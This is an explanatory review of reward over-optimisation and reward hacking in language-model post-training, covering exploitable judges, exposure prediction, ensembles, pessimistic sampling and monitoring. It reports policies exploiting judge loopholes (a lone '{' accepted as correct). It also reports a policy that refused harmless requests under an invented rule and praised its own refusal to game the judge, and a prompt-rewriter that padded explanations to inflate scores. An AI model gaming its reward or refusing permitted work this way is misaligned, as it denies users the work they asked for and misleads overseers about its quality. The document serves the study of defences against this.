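The correlation between proxy score and true reward is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. For four answers with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of −1, 1, −1 and 1 give a correlation of 0.45, while true rewards of −1, 1, 1 and −1 give 0.

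By the covariance rule, further optimisation helps only while this correlation is positive. In this run it stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. With 128 independent values, chance would typically move it by about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was also near zero early in the run, which suggests that the scorer never tracked correctness.

The measure has several weaknesses as a general alarm. It needs a true reward for every answer, which few developers have. GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, but each window covers about 16 prompts with eight answers each, so the measure also picks up differences between prompts. Once nine in ten answers are missing and count as 0, little is left to correlate. Sahoo and Shenk expect the correlation to stay close to 1 for a healthy scorer, but in Gans's three-answer example it started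 at 0.88 and a fall still followed.

Two of their other checks failed. One measured how lawyerly an answer looked, and it reached its maximum during training because, like the proxy, it rewarded length. The other tested whether citations were plausible, but it accepted any case name with two parties of at least three letters each. It passed all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the tuned model's answers to 84 held-out questions, including "Boxx v. Long" five times.

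The study covers one model and one training run, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other models.

### Judges that compare answers with a reference

String matching rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so developers often use a language model to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution to a math problem. A judge may have a dozen such flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first.

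Their predictor is *exposure*, the number of times per training step that the judge can be expected to reward the flaw:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the pattern the judge misses most reliably may not be the first to affect training. This fits the finding by Shang and colleagues that policy gradient acts faster on common outputs than on rare ones.

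Lyu and colleagues tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. The untuned policy almost never produced the 14 patterns they were studying (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included those patterns. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy went on to exploit a pattern. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, ranked the exploited pattern first.

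| Measure | Correct predictions in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 |

In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the other two measures, and exposure was right in all six.

The judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was correct on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was correct on 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

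All the exploitation happened on hard problems. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, a "{", that answer's advantage is 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on problems the policy can rarely solve.

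Exposure predicts which exploit dominates first, but not necessarily which one dominates at the end. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had become dominant by step 300.

The experiment is good evidence of which flaw a policy exploits first, but much weaker evidence of how soon an ordinary policy would find one. In the main runs, the planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, and policies fine-tuned without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The runs also had no KL penalty.

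### Judges that grade open-ended answers

Without a reference answer, a judge has to assess quality directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold scorer. They trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 scores, then tuned three policies against each judge.

Some of the judges gave a mark straight away, and policies tuned against them eventually scored at or near 9, while the gold scorer's marks rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scorer's marks fell later and generally peaked higher, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

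Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a mark, but the strongest policy tuned against them still learned to fool the gold scorer. These judges had seemed to solve the problem, because policies tuned against them also scored increasingly well under the gold scorer, with a rapid improvement after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the strongest policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, was refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples. The researchers rewrote the gold scorer's instructions several times to catch the trick, without success.

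The same trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The judges' accuracy before training did not predict these outcomes. The table shows agreement with the gold scorer on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scorer's final marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
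| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold scorer's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, trained on the gold scorer's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, trained on the gold scorer's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, taught to reason without it | 85.1 | Low |

The two 4B judges agreed with the gold scorer almost equally well, but only one had learned to imitate the gold scorer's written reasoning. That judge probably learned the gold scorer's mistakes too, so both overrated the same answers. Gao and colleagues had warned that shared mistakes would make a gold scorer understate over-optimisation, and here they hid it completely until someone read the answers.

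Rubrics make a judge's task more specific, but many of their criteria are generic. *Rubric Dropout*, whose main runs ended with falling gold scores, gives "well-organized" as an example. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* also reports results for smaller policies, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold scorer:

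| Policy | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Over those last 200 steps, every policy satisfied more than 92% of the training rubrics according to the training judge. The largest policy lost the smallest share of its best score on both tasks, so these runs give no sign that more capable policies lose more, but no policy had more than 8 billion parameters.

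The paper argues that a fixed bias in the gold scorer would shift the whole gold-score curve but couldn't bend it downwards. That is correct, but a gold scorer whose errors change with the policy could bend the curve either way, as the refusals that gpt-oss-120b misjudged show.

One response to this is to use a panel of judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference score counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. If each judge wrongly accepted 10% of failures, all three would accept only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they shared the same errors. Requiring unanimity would also mark down some good answers, since three independent judges that each recognise 90% of successes would all recognise only 73% of them. The panel's scores are therefore more useful for following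 a trend than for measuring the size of the gap.

### Editing the prompt instead of the model

A developer can also leave the policy's parameters unchanged, have a second language model rewrite its instructions, and keep the versions that score best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such systems for reviewing contracts and code. In one, a judge compared the reviewer's explanation of each defect with a human explanation. The rewriting model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

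This is a single author's report of his own systems. It gives no figure for precision, and the pass rates come from single runs on small test suites. Among suites of 100 cases or fewer, only one with 65 cases could produce both percentages, and none of the listed suites has that size, so the rates before and after may cover different cases. Wahi's comparison of optimisation methods repeats the figures without adding independent evidence. The report is a believable example of how prompt editing can exploit a judge, but it is weak evidence for the size of the jump.

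In another incident from the same report, the rewriting model was meant to improve the prompt for a judge of code quality. The proxy was the judge's average error against reference scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies. The code that handled unreadable replies, which was also part of the scorer, silently recorded a 3 for every quality. Because 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A person later caught the mistake.

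### Why some curves never rise

With rubric judges and judges that gave no written reasoning, quality showed the familiar rise and then fall. These judges reward some qualities of good output, so the covariance of proxy score and true reward is positive at first. With the legal scorer, there was no initial gain. The policy's accuracy on 84 questions was 50%, 44% and 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, while its proxy score rose. This resembles the immediate decline that Khalaf and colleagues describe.

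The choice of independent measure also affects the shape of the curve. The legal model's accuracy declined almost at once, while its signed true reward, which counts silence as 0, stayed nearly flat over the same run. In Wahi's prompt-editing case, precision was flat, but the stock passage presumably made the explanations worse to read, and nobody measured that.

With answer-checking judges, over-optimisation may appear late. A policy may train for a hundred steps or more without exploiting a serious flaw in the judge, because it rarely produces the pattern that triggers the flaw, then exploit it quickly once the rewards accumulate. A short trial with such a judge can therefore show no sign of the problem. With the legal scorer, a short trial would have exposed the fault, and there was no good stopping point because the earliest recorded checkpoint was also the best.

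## Making scorers harder to exploit and deciding when to stop

Unlike the legal scorer, most scorers measure something useful, and developers have several ways to improve outputs further before optimisation mainly exploits the scorers' errors. One is to use a few scorers together, in the hope that an output that exploits one won't exploit the rest.

### Combining several scorers

Researchers call such a group an *ensemble*. Suppose three reward models score three summaries of the same council minutes:

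| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| String of names | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Padded | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Only the first model overrates the string of names, but by so much that the string still has a higher mean score than the useful summary. Taking the lowest score, known as *worst-case optimisation*, puts the string of names last. Subtracting half the variance from the mean does too, because the string's three scores have a variance of 0.61, compared with only 0.007 for the useful summary.

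The variance penalty also limits how much a policy can gain by raising a single model's score. With a weight of one half, once one model's score is more than 1 above the mean, raising it further lowers the combined score. The string of names has already reached that point. But no rule in the table helps with the padded summary, because all three models overrate it.

Arbitrary offsets in reward models' scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt, can also distort the worst-case rule. If Model 3 subtracted 5 from all its scores, it would always supply the lowest score, and the rule would ignore the other two models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

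### A test with five reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules in an open-source version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The gold scorer had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the data order and the final layer's starting values. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

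In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with the flipped labels. Over-optimisation did not occur with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

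When PPO raised the five models' mean score under noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5 times. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Much of the apparent gain in the mean therefore came from outputs that some models overrated and others didn't.

Ensembles need fairly little extra training when the members start from the same pretrained model, since only the last stage has to be repeated. Four or five members were enough, and the benefit persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies. But the developer has to run every member on every output during optimisation.

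The randomly flipped labels probably make combining the five models look more effective than it is. The models are likely to fit random mistakes in somewhat different ways, so combining them cancels part of the damage. If people consistently prefer padded answers, all five models can learn that preference, and combining them would not remove it.

### Errors that all the members share

The benefit of averaging depends on how closely the members' errors agree. If each error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k scorers has an error variance of

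ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

In the earlier example of a noisy but harmless scorer, half of the apparent gain was real. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises that share to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers raise it only to 63%, and adding more can't raise it above 67%.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for a way to make the errors less alike. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model learned from. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, from which they built two kinds of ensemble: five models with different pretraining, or five that shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. (The ensembles that Coste and colleagues used were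 of the second kind.)

Different pretraining helped. On Reddit summaries, the researchers used best-of-n and had a larger T5 reward model compare the result with the untuned policy's output:

| Scorer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

With PPO, the larger model's scores still fell in many runs as the policy moved further from its starting point. This happened most with single reward models. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining, it happened only when the members were the smallest size. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little in these experiments, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found the mean less safe, but their noisy labels may have produced more of the isolated mistakes that cautious rules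 catch.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. A policy tuned to be a helpful assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so there was no obvious reason in the data to favour them. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. In a third task, a reward for factual accuracy led to short summaries with few numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

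The researchers suggest that an ensemble's members disagree mainly about borderline cases. Far from the training data, they may all err in the same direction, so neither the variance of their scores nor the lowest score reveals the error. This is why the padded summary ranked first under every rule in the table.

### Cheaper ensembles

Most developers can't pretrain five models from scratch, and later research has mostly tried to reduce the resources ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three final layers, each producing its own score. Under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this did about as well on the gold score as three separate models. It also needed only one pass through the training data, whereas the separate models had three passes each.

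*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study which found that ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a shared model, resisted exploitation better than separate final layers. It also describes averaging the parameters of several reward models to make a single one. Some newer reward models send each answer to a few specialised sub-networks, but this generally makes them slower to run.

Most of these designs save money by sharing a pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues argue that many shared errors come from that model. Cheap ensembles can therefore match expensive ones in a test where the main problem is random error and still fail to correct a preference for lists that their members share.

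### Pessimism with a single scorer

Taking the lowest of several scores is a form of *pessimism*, which means acting on a deliberately low estimate when the evidence is weak. A developer with only one scorer can also be pessimistic by limiting how much a high score counts.

Ordinary best-of-n has no such limit. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues, 2025), which proves that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large. In the council example, it returned only strings of names with 1,000 draws.

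The alternative in that paper uses *rejection sampling*, in which the developer draws outputs one at a time and accepts or rejects each by chance. The chi-squared penalty shows how such a rule can prevent the collapse. Suppose the developer wants the policy p that maximises

(average of r(y) under p) − (β/2) · χ²(p ‖ q)

where r is the proxy score, q is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

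p(y) = q(y) · (r(y) − c)/β

for outputs that score above c, and zero for the rest, where c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, not exponentially as in a tilted policy, so a high score can't make a rare output common unless β is very small.

For the council's summaries, a β of 0.1 makes c about 0.26 and compares with best-of-n as follows:

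| Method | Vague | Useful | String of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 1.7% | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 0.0% | 92.6% | 7.4% |

To apply the rule, the developer draws summaries until one is accepted, which takes about seven draws on average. The developer accepts every string of names, 32% of the useful summaries and none of the vague ones, but strings of names turn up only once in 100 draws. Further draws can improve the estimate of c, but they can't raise the chance that the accepted summary is a string of names above 7.4%.

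β is difficult to choose. At β = 0.01, strings of names would make up 51% of the output. The right value depends on how wrong the scorer is about rare outputs, which can't be determined from the proxy scores alone. Like the chi-squared penalty, the rule does little about a bad output that is already common. Khalaf and colleagues object that such methods need either extra outputs or estimates of additional quantities, such as a divergence.

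### Retraining the scorer between rounds

Developers can also replace a scorer before the policy has exploited it much. They tune the policy for a while, collect preference data on its latest outputs, train a new reward model and continue tuning against that.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much this would help. Let d be the total distance, measured as before by the square root of the KL divergence, and split it into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)). The total is

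R = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds β · d · log k to the true reward. This rests on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances simply add up.

With the invented values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run peaks at a distance of 2.72 with a gain of 1.36. Splitting the same distance into four rounds would gain 3.24. If each round ran to its own peak, the four would gain 5.44 in total, and every further round would add 1.36.

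Such steady progress is doubtful for two reasons. Gao and colleagues warn that the result holds only up to some number of rounds, because their formula becomes unreliable over very short distances. α may also not stay constant, because a policy improved by several rounds may have less left to gain, as the larger policy did in their experiments.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested retraining over several rounds with a gold scorer. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains, which does not fit the assumption of constant coefficients. Policies that over-optimised in an early round often failed to recover, so continuing from them was risky. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer but limited how much later rounds could build on earlier progress.

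The main drawback is that every round needs fresh preference data. New labels also can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making, such as preferring padded answers.

### Updating the reward model at every step

On some tasks, developers can correct the reward model without asking people. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics problems. Its 1.5-billion-parameter reward model received the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and rated how likely the solution was to be correct.

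They also had Math-Verify, a program that extracts final answers and compares them by fixed rules. Its acceptances were much more trustworthy than its rejections. In a test on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. But it rejected 204 correct solutions, often because they presented the answer in an unexpected form.

Each training step worked as follows:

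1. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scored them.
2. GRPO updated the policy using those scores.
3. Math-Verify picked out a correct solution from the 16.
4. A second language model rewrote that solution so that it ended with a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirmed that the answer was wrong.
5. The researchers updated the reward model to score the correct version above the rewritten one.

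The two versions share most of their wording, so a stock phrase that appears in both can't help the reward model tell them apart. This may be why the method works even though the researchers never showed the reward model the policy's actual exploits. But the method depends on the policy still solving some problems, because the reward model gets no update for a problem if Math-Verify finds no correct solution among the 16.

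The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify as scorer | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper gives 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. In that run, the proxy score jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while accuracy on a set of test problems fell sharply. When the reward model was updated, the proxy score stayed near 0.5.

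The comparison with the frozen model is strong evidence that updating prevented the exploitation. But the full method beat Math-Verify by only about half a percentage point, which could be due to chance, and it can't run without that program. Hong and colleagues list the dependence on such tools among the method's limitations, along with the need to train two models and use a third to write wrong answers. For essays or conversation, where no program can confirm that an answer is correct, there is no obvious substitute for step 3.

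### Calculating where best-of-n should stop

A developer who keeps the scorer as it is still has to choose how hard to optimise. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which calculates the number of draws from a labelled sample:

1. Draw outputs from the reference policy and record each one's proxy score and true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with the output's position u in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
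3. For a trial value of n, add up t(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ over all the outputs, where t(u) is the true reward.
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, then round it to a whole number.

The sum is positive if more draws would raise the average true reward and negative if they would lower it. Outputs count in favour of more draws when 1 + n log u is positive, which at n = 12 means outputs above the 92nd percentile. In effect, the sign shows whether the top-ranked outputs are good enough to justify selecting harder.

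Khalaf and colleagues test this on an invented scorer whose true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The best outputs are at the 92nd percentile of score, and the highest-scoring ones are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average true reward proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), and the sum in step 3 reaches zero at the square root of 156, or about 12.5. If the best possible output has a true reward of 1, the output that best-of-n selects averages 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and only 0.27 with 100.

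The same approach applies to two relatives of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of lambda times the proxy score. When lambda is zero, every output is equally likely to be picked, and as lambda grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-Poisson* makes the number of draws random. For evenly spread proxy scores, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of a tilted policy with the same average score. A developer can therefore imitate different strengths of KL penalty without training a new policy for each.

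In their synthetic experiment, where the proxy was wrong only about the top-scoring outputs, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen lambda beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 draws onwards, even when the faulty region was just the top 5%. They also trained new proxies and tested them on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from Coste and colleagues' data. When the true reward rose and then fell with more draws, tuning the number of draws found the peak, and soft best-of-n with the right lambda kept the true reward nearly level after the peak. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best choice was not to select at all.

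The method's main limitation is that it needs true rewards. The labelling happens only once, and the researchers suggest using a strong judge model or an expensive reward model for it. But the method then finds the best stopping point according to that model, so any errors the model shares with the proxy can affect the result.

When labelled outputs are used to estimate the average true reward of best-of-n, nearly all the weight falls on the top-ranked outputs if n is large. A sample of M outputs is then roughly as informative as 2M/n equally weighted ones, so 1,000 labelled outputs are equivalent to only about 20 at n = 100. The estimate is most reliable when true reward starts to fall at a small n.

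The calculation can also return a trough in the true reward instead of a peak, because the sum in step 3 is zero at both. In some runs with noisy labels, the true reward dipped or stayed flat before rising at large n. The developer should therefore check that the sum changes from positive to negative as n increases. The theorem that limits the curve to a single turn does not cover soft best-of-n, and the researchers found the calculation numerically unstable for that method.

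### Watching for the turn during training

During reinforcement learning, the developer can save versions of the policy and have a second scorer rate outputs from each. If the developer never uses this *held-out scorer* in training, a fall in its ratings while the proxy score rises is good evidence of over-optimisation. Once it is part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it too.

A steady rise in the held-out score is much weaker evidence of progress, because the held-out scorer may not be fully independent of the one being optimised. The two reward models that Bai and colleagues compared could share any bias that ran through all of their preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models rated outputs chosen by another model more favourably when the two shared the same pretraining.

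They also compared two evaluators on the same policies: the larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data and was prompted to choose the better output. PaLM 2's judgments showed quality falling in more cases as the policy moved away from its starting point. A developer who relied on the T5 model might therefore have kept training after quality had peaked.

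Simple counts can reveal errors that a whole group of scorers shares. The T5 ensembles did not detect the overuse of lists, but the rise in the share of answers formatted as lists, from 8% to about 50%, was easy to measure. Average length, the amount of copied text and the share of numbers in a summary are also easy to track. A large change from what people preferred in the original data is a reason to read some outputs, although this method misses features that nobody thought to count.

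Periodic ratings by people avoid errors that models share, but they take a lot of work. Suppose a policy's win rate against a fixed reference falls from 60% to 55% between two saved versions. For that difference to be twice its standard error, people would have to judge about 780 outputs from each version. But because the quality curve is fairly flat near its peak, a few well-spaced checks can be enough.

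### Whether accuracy predicts resistance

Choosing a robust scorer before training begins would be much simpler. The usual guide is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of outputs with known preferences or correct answers. Accuracy is somewhat informative, since larger reward models tend to be more accurate and, in several of the experiments, also supported higher gold scores.

Accuracy is a poor guide, though, when comparing scorers that are similarly accurate. The 25 large reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two of them with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. The models looked almost interchangeable on the accuracy test because it used ordinary outputs and included few of the outputs on which they differed.

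In experiments by Hong and colleagues, benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to whether a policy could exploit a scorer. Their reward model was 89.4% accurate on a benchmark of mathematics solutions, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. Yet both policies collapsed when trained against the frozen reward model and improved when trained against Math-Verify. Updating the reward model during training prevented the collapse but left its benchmark accuracy almost unchanged, at around 89.7%.

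Math-Verify probably did so well because it rarely made the type of error that a policy can exploit. It wrongly accepted only 3% of the incorrect solutions. It also wrongly rejected 37% of the correct ones, but false rejections slow learning rather than giving the policy something to exploit. For answer-checking tasks, a developer would learn more by looking at false acceptances separately, especially on the strange outputs that appear late in training. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure also accounts for how often the policy will produce wrongly accepted outputs.

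A more direct test is to optimise against each candidate scorer and measure the result with something independent. This can take a lot of computing. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for best-of-n. The developer can reuse the answers to test other scorers. However, best-of-n tests a scorer only on answers the reference policy already writes occasionally. It may miss an exploit that a policy would reach only after hundreds of reinforcement learning steps, so even a scorer that passes needs monitoring during training.
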